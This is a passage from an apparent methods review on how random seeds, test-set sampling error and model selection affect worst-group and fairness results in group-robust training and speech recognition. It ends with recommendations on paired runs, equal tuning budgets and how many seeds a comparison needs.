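The error figures given with the best-known group DRO results appear to show the sampling error of the test group rather than variation between training runs. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO's worst-group accuracy as 91.4 ± 1.1% on Waterbirds and 88.9 ± 2.3% on CelebA, with the same accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues published. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so the sampling error at 88.9% accuracy is √(0.889 × 0.111 / 180), or 2.3 points. Waterbirds has 642 test images in each of its two waterbird groups, and the same formula gives 1.1 points. Both errors can be calculated from a single training run.

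Octadion and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2.7 points across seeds in worst-group accuracy for a version of group DRO that trains only the final layer. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) ran group DRO and resampling with three seeds on four datasets. With randomly assigned training groups, the standard deviations were 0.5 to 2.6 points for group DRO and 1.1 to 5.5 points for resampling, so resampling, the simpler method, was not clearly more consistent.

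Methods that don't use group labels can be less stable. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), CVaR DRO, which trains on the cases with the highest losses, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.1 ± 7.1% on Waterbirds and an average accuracy of 90.7 ± 0.7%. The spread also depends on the dataset. *ProME* (2026) reports standard deviations over ten seeds for a new group-robust method of about 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA, but 5.5 on Colored MNIST.

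Published tables may make these methods look steadier than they are. The 2025 paper on superclasses leaves out some results because of "consistently subpar or unstable performance". Octadion and colleagues excluded 33 of their 200 runs because worst-group accuracy fell below a minimum they had set for each method. They list the excluded runs and repeat the analysis with them included.

There is very little evidence of this kind on mixup. Over NH-Fair's five runs, plain mixup's worst-group performance had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.3 points on the four datasets shown earlier, similar to the other methods. No study appears to have tested whether LISA or fair mixup varies more with the seed than ordinary training does. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) comes closest, with a method that trains on averaged representations. Over five seeds and one fixed data split, the standard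 deviation was 0.4 points for accuracy and 0.5 points for its equalized-odds measure. The dataset is Adult according to the text, but MEPS, a medical survey, according to the table's heading. The paper doesn't report how much any single group's error varied.

### Seeds that ordinary validation does not catch

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, September 2026) compared the effect of the seed in speech recognition with that of a design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. The researchers adapted a speech model with two billion parameters, using 460 hours of recordings. They tried five compression levels, from 168 to 63 audio tokens per ten seconds, and six seeds at the standard level.

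They measured each group's word error rate, which is roughly the share of words that the system gets wrong, and calculated

normalised gap = (highest group's rate − lowest group's rate) / overall rate

In a smaller grid, they combined three seeds with three compression levels and worked out how much of the variation in this gap each factor explained:

| Groups defined by | Explained by the seed | Explained by compression |
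|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Accent | 91.0% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | 4.9% | 90.8% |

The random seed caused more spread than compression did in 23 of 30 combinations of grouping and metric. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, it did so in only 6, although it still explained most of the variation between accents. Training for three passes instead of one did not reduce the seed's effect.

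Ordinary validation did not reveal how much results varied between seeds. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six seeds' error rates differed by up to 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the best validation result had the highest error rate. Among Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, error rates differed by up to 4.68 points across seeds, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

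A larger test set does not remove the variation between runs. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for one run shrank to a ninth of its width, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. All runs started from the same weights, and 78% of the spread in the ethnicity gap remained after they turned off dropout. This fits with data order being the main cause, but they did not rule out small differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

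### Choosing a model without fooling oneself

Average validation accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy because it weights each group by its size. Researchers therefore usually choose models by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this for every method it compares, including those that use no group labels in training. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer who has no group labels cannot expect the same results. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) proposes a measure of the difference, the "Price of Unawareness". A value above 1 means that a method's worst-group accuracy was lower when the model was chosen without group labels than when it was chosen with them.

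Some methods also train on the validation data. In *ProME*, last-layer retraining on validation data beat the same procedure on training data by 18.7 points on Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387, the difference was 1.8 points. One possible reason is that the network has already memorised the 56 images, so refitting the final layer on them helps little. If one method trains on labelled validation data while another uses it only to pick a checkpoint, the first method gets more information.

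Developers without group labels can try to create substitutes. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses a trained model to divide the validation data into "environments", then picks the candidate with the best accuracy in its worst environment. One way of dividing the data produced environments whose group shares differed by 28.7% on average. The approach works only if group shares differ between environments, and a developer without any labels cannot check that directly.

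Validation scores are noisy even with labels. If ten models are all truly 80% accurate on a group with 100 validation cases, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 86% by luck. Its accuracy on new cases will still be 80%. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

The problem grows with the number of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) applied artistic styles to photographs and treated each combination of subject and style as a group, so 12 subjects and 12 styles made 144 groups. On the harder datasets, the worst group's accuracy was often close to zero whatever the settings, so the tuning software couldn't use it to tell which settings were better.

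Mussard and colleagues then tuned a simple method, which cuts every group to the same size, by its average accuracy on the three worst groups. On a dataset of textures with at least 16 groups, this gave better worst-group accuracy on test data than tuning by the single worst group. With 64 groups, even tuning by average accuracy did slightly better than tuning by the worst group. Each result is an average over 50 runs, with five seeds for each of ten selections of subjects and styles. They use the three-group average only to choose a model, and still use the single worst group for the final evaluation.

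### What a credible comparison reports

A paper should state how many seeds it used and what the seed controlled, since a new seed may change only the data order or also the split into training and test data. It should report each group's accuracy and number of test cases, with separate intervals for variation between runs and for sampling error in the test set. It should include failed runs in the results, or at least in a second version of them.

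Pairing runs can make a comparison much more precise. In the invented example below, two methods share the same data split and data order for each seed, and the figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 84 | 78 | 82 | 76 | 80 |
| Method B | 82 | 85 | 81 | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

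If a researcher treats these as ten unrelated runs, the two-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 points and could easily be chance. If the researcher pairs them by seed, the standard error is only 0.4 points. Pairing helps only if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other. Ganesh and colleagues' results suggest that sharing the data order contributes more to this tendency than sharing the initial weights, although the same order may affect two training methods differently.

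Each method should also get the same number of tuning trials. Even if the settings make no difference, the best of 20 independent scores with a standard deviation of 2 points will be nearly 4 points above the average. The selection rule and access to group labels should be the same too, and the test data should be set aside until the end.

The number of seeds a study needs depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and on the smallest true difference worth detecting, d. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level with unpaired runs, the standard formula is

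seeds per method ≈ 15.7 × (σ / d)²

Ginjala and colleagues calculated that one accent measure would need 94 seeds, which they describe as "more than anyone will train". If worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 4 seeds per method, a 2-point difference about 16, and a 1-point difference about 63. Many of the studies of group DRO, mixup and last-layer retraining used three to five seeds.
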